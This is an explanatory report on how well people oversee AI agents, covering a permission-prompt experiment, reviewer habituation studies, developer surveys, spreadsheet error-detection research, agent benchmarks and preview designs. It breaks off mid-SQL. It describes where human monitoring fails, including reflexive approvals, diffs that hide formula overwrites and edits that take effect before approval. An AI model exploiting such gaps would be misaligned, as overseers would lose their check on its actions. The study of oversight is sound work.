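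Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that such a setting makes people look more careless than they are. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory experiment in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a banking website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. Developers working on code they cared about might therefore have caught more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

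The vendor tested only one kind of error, a command that deletes files. A tester who understood the command needed no other information to refuse it. Finding a wrong country in the customer table takes more work, so reviewers might catch it even less often. But a diff of the table shows a country name that anyone can read, while many people find shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) hard to follow. The experiment concerns coding agents and gives no direct estimate for edits to spreadsheets or databases.

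Anthropic also does not report what share of harmless commands the testers refused, or what share the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Without those figures, the catch rates don't show which was better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, since refusing everything would catch every dangerous command.

Anthropic published the experiment to defend a change to its own product, and it chose both the task and the measure. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But Willison noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting hidden malicious instructions.

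The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (live systems that others depend on), which would usually include a shared customer database. This advice makes sense if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed theirs, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether they do.

### Why do users approve commands but reject plans?

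Alongside the experiment, Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands in the prompts are probably safe and routine, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

As with the customer table, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous (an invented figure) and that users catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Only about one refusal in 220 would then involve a dangerous command. In nearly all refusals, the user would be turning down a harmless command, perhaps because it was slow or unnecessary, or because the user had changed their mind.

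Standing rules, which settle in advance whether to allow, refuse or ask about a whole kind of action, make the figure even harder to interpret. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Such rules remove routine commands from the prompts and the most permissive users' decisions from the data. Both effects should make users more likely to refuse the remaining prompts, yet they approve nearly all of them. This somewhat supports Anthropic's suspicion, although almost all of the remaining commands could still be safe.

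The plan figure rules out one explanation, that this agent's users approve whatever it shows them. They see a plan before the work starts, when they are probably still thinking about the task, and it is in ordinary language and easy to change. A command arrives in the middle of the work, may be hard to read, and blocks progress until the user answers.

These rates don't show that people catch more errors in plans, because the 39% is a rejection rate and nobody has established how many of those plans were wrong. A user might reject a sound plan after thinking of something to add. The two rates may also depend on each other. If users correct the plan first, most of the commands that follow from it should be acceptable, so someone who rejected 39% of plans and then approved 97% of commands could be doing everything right. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to plant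 the same error in both. For example, some reviewers of the customer table could see the error as a line in the plan ("treat every Paris as the one in France"), while others see a command that applies this rule.

Until someone runs such a test, the experiment with the testers is the best evidence that a high approval rate hides missed dangers, despite the limits already described. Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues offer some support from real projects, since the developers they interviewed rarely watched their agents work.

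### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

One study has followed the same reviewers long enough to address whether people become less careful over months of real work. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes for others to review before the project adopts them. A pull request is more like a batch of edits to a shared table than a prompt about a single command is. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents, made over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten.

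Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had with such requests. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over several of the ten groups. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

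(These rates are much lower than the 97% for Claude Code's prompts partly because a review on GitHub does not have to end in a decision. Many reviewers only leave comments.)

Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That interval includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long people spent reading. Yu and colleagues think growing queues are the most likely reason for the delay.

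The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned from good experience that they could trust the agents, struggled with a growing workload, or become habituated. The researchers favour habituation combined with workload, but acknowledge that the agents may have improved, since all four they compared received updates during the period.

Some checks narrow the possible explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, approval of human code in the same projects had fallen to 29.1% while approval of agents' code had risen, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The typical pull request from an agent did not get shorter, so reviewers were not simply approving smaller changes. People who reviewed the work of several agents became more approving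 of most of those agents by similar amounts, which makes it less likely that one agent's improvement produced the whole trend.

None of these checks separates habituation from a general improvement in agents, so Yu and colleagues also compared the effect of each reviewer's experience with that of the calendar date. If agents had improved for everyone, approval should have risen with the date even among reviewers with the same experience. They found that experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. But each reviewer's experience grows with the date, so the two effects are hard to tell apart for any one person, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews. People who work with an agent for months may also learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them, which would improve the proposals and give reviewers good reason to approve more of them.

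Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments as evidence. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comments don't measure inspection very well. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to question or correct, so a person who carefully reads a faultless change may write nothing. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read as closely as before.

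The study gives good evidence that people approve more of the agents' work as they gain experience with it, but not more human work. It doesn't show whether they also catch a smaller share of the errors, because nobody knows which pull requests contained errors. Anthropic knew which command in its experiment was dangerous, but the testers had no stake in the outcome. A stronger study would follow real reviewers and trace the defects that later appeared in the code they had approved.

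### What developers report about themselves

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and distinguished between reviewing the code an agent writes and approving the actions it takes while working. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that was not statistically significant.

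The sample is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. Wu and colleagues' results are compatible with careful code reviewers being anywhere from a good deal less likely to somewhat more likely than others to approve actions without scrutiny. The survey does show that many people who consider themselves careful with code do not take the same care with actions. This may matter because an action can have effects that never appear in the code. Suppose the agent editing the customer table sends all 10,000 addresses to an outside mapping service to check them. The diff shows every changed cell, but a reviewer could inspect each one without learning that the customer list had been sent outside the company.

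Developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions carelessly. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the careless approvals came first. Some developers may have learned about the problems because their own careless approvals had caused one.

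Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and database configuration changes, without close review. A diff may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more inclined to look at diffs.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Among those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and they could choose more than one description of how they handled them.

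| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The interviews suggest why people stop reading. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third described shipping work under a three-hour deadline without reading any of it and relying on a test afterwards. Only the second is habituation in the strict sense. The other two were trading care for speed, and a different-looking prompt would probably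 not have changed that.

For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Software that learned from the participant with the deadline might infer that this person wanted everything approved in future. The same warning would apply to a shared-data tool that stopped prompting for approval of country cells after a hurried manager had approved fifty.

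The share of people who say they read carefully (47.7%) can't be compared directly with the share who caught the dangerous command (13.6%), because the figures come from different groups and someone can read a command carefully without recognising the danger in it. But the Android study gives reason to suspect that the self-reports are too favourable, and Salerno and colleagues think their own figure for people who have become less careful is probably too low.

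The claim that people take more care over deletions and unexpected requests also needs checking against behaviour. Reviewing selectively would be a good use of time, since most requests need little attention, but it depends on noticing which requests are unusual. People who have stopped reading may not notice. The testers' dangerous command should have prompted a closer look, but 910 of the 1,053 people approved it.

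Both surveys relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly or carelessly. The exact percentages may not hold for developers in general, let alone for people who approve changes to spreadsheets.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Approving without reading would matter less if people supervised the agent in some other way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

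Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a rising approval rate does not necessarily mean that people have stopped supervising. It could also help explain why 57% of the developers who answered Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

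The figures don't show that the new strategy catches as many errors as the old one. An agent that runs without stopping gives its user more occasions to interrupt, so the interruption rate would rise somewhat even if people were no more watchful. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. In 17% of cases, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they had enough help to continue on their own. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up on it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

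The most common reason developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes that went beyond the request (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but people also seem to watch mainly for whether the agent is doing what they asked, which would fit the high rejection rate for plans. A reviewer who checks mainly for that can easily miss a wrong value in a shared table. Filling the empty cell with "France" looks like what the manager asked for, even if the country is wrong.

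People may also not have time to interrupt a database edit. A programmer can often stop an agent halfway through a long task and discard the unfinished code, but a single database command can change all 1,000 cells before anyone can reach for the keyboard. If the software commits the change immediately, other people who use the table may be working with the wrong values before anyone thinks to stop the command.

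## How well do people find errors in spreadsheets, with and without a preview?

People who approve commands without reading them might still be good at finding errors when they do look. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how well people check spreadsheets by planting errors in a workbook and counting how many of them participants find. The participants know their job is to look for errors and have no other work to get back to, so most of them should do better than a busy reviewer. The share of errors they find is a catch rate, although for a finished spreadsheet rather than a list of proposed edits.

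### Searching for planted errors

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) asked 30 accountants and 30 business students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two errors. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but participants found only about 55% of them. Accountants did better on accounting errors. People with spreadsheet expertise worked faster but found no more of the formula errors than novices.

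A second experiment, reported in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), varied how the spreadsheet looked. In it, 113 business students searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight errors and found about half. Those who worked on paper found more than those who worked on a screen, but took longer. Being able to see the formulas made no detectable difference. One group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. This did not help them find errors either, though they seemed to report fewer correct cells as wrong.

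Later experiments gave similar results. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average catch rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko summarises, people building spreadsheets alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

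Even after an inspection catches 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet, a total can still be likely to be wrong. Suppose that a total depends on a chain of 100 cells, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong, and that any error makes the total wrong. If errors are independent, the total has about a 98% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰). Removing 60% of the errors leaves 1.56% of cells wrong, and the total still has about a 79% chance of being wrong. This fits what professional inspectors find. Of 85 working spreadsheets that Panko lists from intensive inspections, 94% contained errors.

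### Which errors people miss

The average hides large differences between types of error. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, give detailed results from a 2004 experiment by Anderson. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience. Anderson also ran 11 automated checking tools on it. Some of the results were:

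| Planted error | Found by people | Found by tools (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula uses the wrong range of cells | 57% | 9% |
| Formula uses an incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% | 9% |

Participants found 37% of the errors on average, and no error was found by more than 58% of participants. The typing error matters most for a table of customers because it is a wrong value that doesn't come from a formula. Two thirds of participants missed it, and none of the tools flagged it.

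*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 professionals who use spreadsheets at work with 34 accounting and finance students. Participants searched a three-sheet workbook containing 42 errors and corrected the ones they found. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. Both groups did worst on spelling mistakes and other clerical errors, of which the professionals corrected 17% and the students 11%. Most of the professionals thought these errors were irrelevant. They would matter more in a customer table, where a misspelled name can create a duplicate customer.

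Experience didn't always help. One formula issued a warning when costs exceeded 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula exactly twice, and none of them corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't examine the number closely. With only 13 professionals, the difference could also be due to chance.

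Another formula, which drew on a different sheet, referred to the wrong cell and wrongly multiplied the result by four. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it. Six more noticed a problem but did not fix it correctly, usually because they found the bad reference and missed the multiplication. This is somewhat encouraging for review, since a reviewer needs to notice only one fault to refuse a proposed edit, and 11 of the 13 would have done so. Anyone who then repaired the formula by hand could easily have put a new error into the workbook.

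An error of omission, such as a missing row for one of a company's costs, is even harder to find because there is no faulty cell to look at. Panko reports that omissions made up between 31% and 53% of the errors in two experiments on building spreadsheets, and that people who inspect spreadsheets usually detect very few of them.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones people make, so Aurigemma and Panko used 97 errors that students had made by accident while building an income forecast. Other students found 56% of them, close to the usual rate for planted errors. They found 69% of the slips made in entering a formula or number, but only 48% of the errors that came from a wrong plan, where the formula can look tidy and do exactly what its author intended.

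Five people ran two checking tools on the spreadsheets from that experiment, knowing where the errors were, and recorded a useful flag in only 5 of 970 opportunities. The tools had done far better in earlier tests with planted errors, perhaps because the testers had planted the kinds of error that the tools look for. Aurigemma and Panko also mention a study of 50 business workbooks in which automated tools led inspectors to most of the errors they found. The inspectors averaged 3.25 hours per workbook and did not involve the workbooks' authors, so they may have missed many planning errors that no tool would have flagged.

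### Groups and time

More inspectors find more errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. The benefit came entirely from combining the members' lists, so three people could review separately and merge their lists without meeting.

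If errors were equally hard to find and people missed them independently, three inspectors together would catch 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The actual figure was 83%, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Bishop and McDaid found the same pattern when they combined the results of every possible trio of their students. The trios caught 81% on average, where independent misses would have given about 93%. A second reviewer who looks at the same screen as the first therefore adds less than the individual catch rates suggest. A reviewer with other information, such as someone in accounts who knows the customer in Texas, might add more.

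Inspection is also slow. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), an article on spreadsheets in financial reporting, the students in Panko's 1999 experiment took about 45 minutes to inspect some 20 different formulas, or just over two minutes each. At that speed, 200 different formulas would take seven and a half hours. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial inspections take an average of about 50 hours per person, in teams of three to five.

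People who looked at more cells corrected more errors. In Bishop and McDaid's data, the share of cells that a participant inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. A cell counted as inspected if someone selected it for more than 0.3 seconds or edited it, so every correction also counted as an inspection, which strengthens the relationship a little. The result still suggests that many errors survive because nobody looks at the cell. A preview could reduce this problem by showing reviewers the changed cells.

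### How often do AI agents get workbooks wrong?

Performance depends heavily on the size of the task. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains 912 questions from online Excel forums, most of which involve one or two sheets. The best agents now correctly answer more than 90% of a verified set of 400 of these questions. In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (2026), Sigurðarson reported a score of 91.25% for an agent from the spreadsheet company GRID, and GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* put the top entry on the public leaderboard at 94.25%.

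Larger jobs go wrong much more often. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks in which an agent completes a financial model, repairs a faulty workbook or makes charts. The average workbook has almost 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells. Except for charts, a task counts as correct only if every cell in the finished workbook is right, including those the agent should have left alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested in early 2026, succeeded on 34.9% of the tasks.

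Scores for single cells were much higher. On the financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 put the right value in 89.7% of the cells it had to change but got only 34% of the workbooks entirely right. In the other 66%, then, about 84% of those cells were correct on average. A reviewer who checked a few of them could find no errors, even though about one in six was wrong.

Agents were worst at finding errors already in a workbook. When the instructions did not say where the errors were, Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired 12% of the workbooks. It set the right value in 87% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong sign, but in only 40% when a formula counted something twice. A second agent that inspects the first one's edits may therefore catch some errors but miss many others. Agents most often failed because they had not inspected the workbook enough or had changed the wrong cells.

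These models are no longer the best available. The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, tests whether agents can build financial models that would take an expert at least five hours. In the October update, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.7%, taking about half an hour per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 23.7% of the tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, scored 52.6%. These results show that agents have improved a lot since early 2026 but still make errors in long chains of calculations. The newer benchmark gives partial credit, so its scores don't show how many workbooks were entirely right.

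The Vals AI results also suggest looking for those errors in the numbers, not only in the formulas. When Claude Fable 5.1 built a workbook from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong value. A reviewer who read only the formulas could approve a workbook in which more than a third of the checked numbers were wrong.

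### What a diff shows and what it hides

A cell-level diff compares the workbook before and after an edit, one cell at a time, so the reviewer doesn't have to search thousands of unchanged cells. Whether it exposes an error depends on which cell properties it compares.

Suppose the company with the customer table keeps 240 invoices, each for $2,000, in rows 2 to 241 of another sheet. A summary cell adds them up with =SUM(F2:F241) and shows $480,000. An agent adds ten more invoices in rows 242 to 251 but extends the formula only to =SUM(F2:F250), which leaves out the last invoice. The total becomes $498,000 when it should be $500,000.

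The $498,000 total is wrong but looks plausible, because the company has added invoices and the total has risen. A tax cell that takes 20% of the total now shows $99,600, which is $400 too low but looks just as plausible. The reviewer's chance of noticing would depend on the type of preview.

| The preview displays | The reviewer sees | What the reviewer needs to notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted cells | The summary cell in colour | The formula and the last row, neither of which is on display |
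| Old and new values | $480,000 becomes $498,000 | The fact that the new invoices add up to $20,000 |
| Old and new formulas | F241 becomes F250 | The fact that the last invoice is in row 251 |
| The range, outlined on the invoice sheet | A box that stops one row too early | A look at the end of the list |
| Dependent cells | Tax rises from $96,000 to $99,600 | The correct tax, or the correct total |

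The outline makes an incomplete range easiest to see, because it shows the range next to the data it should cover. A diff of formulas helps only someone who knows where the invoices end. About half of Anderson's participants found an incomplete range when they could explore the whole spreadsheet. Galletta's 1996 experiment gives little reason to think that displaying formulas is enough, but Galletta's participants had to inspect every formula on the page, and a diff would have shown them the one that had changed.

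Comparing only values can also hide an edit. If the agent replaces the formula with the typed number 498000, the cell looks the same as before, but the total will stay at $498,000 when someone adds another invoice. Typed numbers inside formulas are one of the ten kinds of error in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, and Claude Opus 4.6 set the right value in only about 40% of the affected cells.

Many people check a spreadsheet by looking at whether its results seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers this a good way to start but knows of no evidence that it substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. A more basic problem is that reviewers often have no known right answer to compare the results with. For example, if a company calculates its tax only in that spreadsheet, a reviewer can't look the figure up elsewhere.

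An edit sometimes contains the figures needed to check it. In the example, the total should rise by $20,000, the sum of the new invoices, but it rises by only $18,000. Software could show these two figures side by side, so the reviewer would not have to read a formula. Panko similarly points out that when people change an existing spreadsheet, they can compare the main results before and after, because the old version shows what should have stayed the same. For example, filling in empty country cells should not change the number of customers or the total of their invoices before tax. This check would not show whether a customer is in France, but it would catch an agent that had deleted a row or overwritten a column of prices.

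Reviewers need to see more than the value of a dependent cell on another sheet. Bishop and McDaid thought that more people would have corrected the faulty cross-sheet formula if they could have seen the other cell's value, formula and headings without leaving the sheet. The same information would help in a preview. "Summary!B2 changed" is much less useful than a line that also gives the cell's label, "Total invoiced", and lists the tax calculation that depends on it.

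### ColDeco and InkSync

Some designers have tried to reduce the work of checking by showing how software arrived at a result. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) built ColDeco, a tool for inspecting spreadsheet formulas written by a language model. It splits a long formula into helper columns, each containing one intermediate step. It also picks out a few summary rows that represent the different ways the formula behaves. For example, if a formula that extracts the town from an address fails only when the address has a flat number, a summary row could show the reviewer that case.

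In a study of ColDeco, 24 participants judged whether formulas from a language model were correct. They found the helper columns and summary rows useful and preferred having both. They particularly liked the helper columns, but wanted to know how the tool chose the summary rows. This matters because a reviewer who checks eight rows out of 10,000 relies on the tool to have included the row with the problem. The participants' preferences don't show how many more errors a reviewer would catch with the tool.

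*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a tool for editing documents, not spreadsheets. A language model proposes edits inside the text, and the writer accepts or rejects each one. If an edit adds information missing from the document, InkSync warns the writer and helps them check it with a web search. It also records which text came from the model, so someone else can audit the document later. In two studies, people edited more accurately and efficiently with InkSync than with an ordinary chat interface.

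The warning would be useful in a customer table. An agent that corrects "Pariss" to "Paris" adds no new claim, but one that fills an empty cell with "France" does. A preview could distinguish these edits and require evidence only for new claims. However, the InkSync studies involved prose, and a writer usually knows more about what a document should contain than a sales manager knows about 10,000 customers.

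### Pista, an agent that pauses at each step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on reviewing an agent's work in a spreadsheet, in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They first watched eight people use an early prototype that highlighted every cell it changed. Several said the highlighting didn't help them check the result because they couldn't see the logic behind the values. Clicking on each cell to read its formula was impractical when the agent had changed a large range. Participants also hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps.

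The researchers then built Pista, an agent that runs in a panel beside an Excel worksheet. It first lists its planned actions and its assumptions, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit the list. It then works in steps, pausing whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the ranges the formula reads and writes. The user can ask a question, request a correction or continue. A correction that affects later steps creates a new branch, and the user can switch back to the old one.

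Sixteen people each did one task with Pista and one with a baseline agent with all these features removed, and the researchers varied the order. The baseline changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. The tasks included looking up prices on another sheet, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates. Each task had five parts and was meant to take up to 15 minutes.

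| Measure | Pista | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

With Pista, participants wrote much shorter prompts and afterwards explained more of what the agent had done and why. They also rated Pista more helpful and easier to control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

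The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better with Pista. Participants completed an average of 2.65 out of five parts, compared with 2.5 with the baseline. Scores varied between participants by more than this (the standard deviations were 0.31 and 0.40), so the difference could easily be chance. People who had followed the agent through every step still left almost half of the requirements unmet, possibly in part because of the time limit.

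People found about three more issues in every eight sessions with Pista, on average, but Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test for the difference. The researchers did not plant a known set of errors, so we can't tell what share of the errors people caught. Pista may have helped people notice more of the errors, or its pauses may have given them more things to object to. The count also included problems that the tool pointed out, so some of the increase may not have come from people's own checking.

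In their explanations, participants who used the baseline mostly talked about where the agent had gone wrong, while those who used Pista talked more about the agent's steps and formulas. Understanding a formula better should help people find errors in it, but a detailed explanation can still leave out the mistake.

One participant, P9, trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, which P9 considered an important advantage for wider use at work. P7 checked the work manually but also ended up trusting it more. Sabouri and colleagues interpret the increase in trust as calibrated, meaning that it matched the evidence, because people could inspect each step. But trust is calibrated only if people rely more on correct work and less on faulty work. In this study, trust rose noticeably while the share of correct work rose from 0.50 to 0.53. P9 may have let the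 visible steps replace the checking they were meant to support.

P9's comment fits what Parasuraman and Manzey called complacency, but it is one person's comment, not a measured decline in checking. A session with a single short task can't show whether this attitude is common or gets stronger with time.

### Does taking part beat reviewing afterwards?

Sabouri and colleagues argue from their results that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review of finished work will not be enough. They also say that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed.

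This is to be expected because a wrong assumption is easier to see when it first appears than after 500 cells depend on it, and correcting it early saves the agent from repeating the work. Participants could also compare each step with what they would have done themselves. One noticed a decision about conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values, and said they would not otherwise have thought to check it.

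The experiment does not separate the effect of taking part from the effects of Pista's other features. Baseline users received a summary, with no diff, list of formulas or outline of the ranges. They might have found just as many errors if they had received all of Pista's explanations and formulas at the end. Five participants said that the editable list of assumptions, which appears before the agent starts work, showed them discrepancies they would have missed. Their comments support reviewing a plan at least as much as reviewing every step.

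Fifteen of the 16 participants switched between branches, ten used the explanations, and only six used the display of formulas and ranges. Because so few used the formula display, it was presumably not responsible for most of the benefit.

A fairer test would have four groups. Two would review each step, and two would review only the finished spreadsheet. In each pair, one group would see formulas and ranges, and the other would see a plain summary. The researchers would plant the same errors for everyone, including an incomplete range and an omission. They would record how many errors people caught, how often they rejected correct work, and how long they took. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether people start approving steps without reading them, as many people do with other prompts.

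Some errors are also easier to see in the finished model. If two steps each add shipping costs to a total, both formulas may look right by themselves, and a reviewer can see that shipping was counted twice only once the model is complete. People who review each step would still need to check the whole model.

Pista ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored only 26% on the benchmark from Vals AI. A stronger agent would make fewer errors, so pausing to check each step would reveal one less often, and the results may overstate how useful step-by-step review is with current agents. But longer tasks have more intermediate decisions, and the participants thought step-by-step control would be more useful there.

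### One formula instead of 500 highlighted cells

The study's most useful idea for previews may be what Sabouri and colleagues call a semantic diff. It shows the operation that caused the changes, with its inputs and scope, instead of listing every changed cell as an ordinary diff does. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the reviewer sees the formula and its explanation once instead of 500 highlights. This reduces the reviewer's work without limiting the review to a random sample.

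Showing the rule behind a set of changes works well when a single rule produced them all. A reviewer can question "Fill empty country cells from the name of the town" after reading it once, but can easily pass over "France" in row 812. If an agent judged each address separately, though, a one-line rule describes its work only approximately. A sound rule can also fail in a few rows, for instance where two customers have the same name and the lookup returns the wrong one. A good preview would therefore show the rule first, then any cells that don't follow it and rows where it gives unusual results, much like ColDeco's summary rows.

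A plain-language explanation can also be right while the formula is wrong. In one *SpreadsheetBench 2* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a model of a bank. It calculated book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding, which is the textbook definition. But its formulas referred to cells that did not match the workbook's layout, and only 4.1% of the cells it had to change were correct. A reviewer who read that definition would have had good reason to agree with it. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed a preview that showed the label of each cell the formula used.

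### Do edits land before or after approval?

A spreadsheet agent can wait for approval before it edits cells, or edit them first and invite the user to undo the changes. Sabouri and colleagues treated the second approach as typical when they designed their baseline. Pista also appears to apply each step before it pauses, since the panel shows the formula it has applied and highlights the affected cells. Going back to an earlier branch restores the old state.

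For someone working alone, the difference is small. In a shared workbook that saves automatically, colleagues may see the new values while the reviewer is still reading the explanation. An accountant could copy a tax figure from the summary sheet during one of the pauses. The person using the agent then seems to be approving changes before they happen, but is reviewing changes that have already taken effect.

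Excel's list of recent changes and Google Sheets' version history help people investigate an edit after it has taken effect. Both can show what a cell contained before, and version history can restore an earlier copy. Neither holds an edit back until a reviewer approves it, so colleagues can see a wrong value before anyone has checked it.

An agent editing a spreadsheet can overwrite existing data. After reviewing the tasks its agent had failed, GPT for Work listed a stronger rule for the agent to check that cells are empty or safe to overwrite before filling them. A diff that shows old values would reveal such an overwrite, but a written summary might mention only the new column the agent created.

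Spreadsheet products from well-known AI companies can also be inaccurate. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested four of them, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, on 30 of its harder tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%. Human operators gave each product only the instructions and the file, so the test does not show what a user could have achieved by correcting the product along the way.

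These products change often, so a team can learn more from a short test than from a button labeled "review". Two people can open a copy of a shared workbook. One can ask the agent to change a cell while the other watches whether the new value appears before anyone approves it. They can then ask the agent to replace a formula with the number it currently produces. If the preview shows no change, it compares only values, and reviewers will have to open the cells to check for formulas.

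## How can a change to a database be inspected before it is committed?

Unlike the spreadsheet tools above, a database can make an edit and hide it from other users until someone decides whether to keep it. It does this with a transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. When an agent opens a transaction and runs its update, the new values are normally visible only through its own connection to the database. A reviewer who opens the table in another window still sees the old values, so the agent's software has to show the reviewer the pending rows. A COMMIT command then makes the change permanent, or a ROLLBACK command discards it.

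### An update with a filter that is too broad

Suppose the manager of the customer table asks an agent to move all customers in Washington state to the western sales team. The agent writes this in SQL, the language that most databases use for reading and changing data:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers
SET sales_team = 'West'
WHERE address LIKE '%Washington%'
RETURNING id, address, state,
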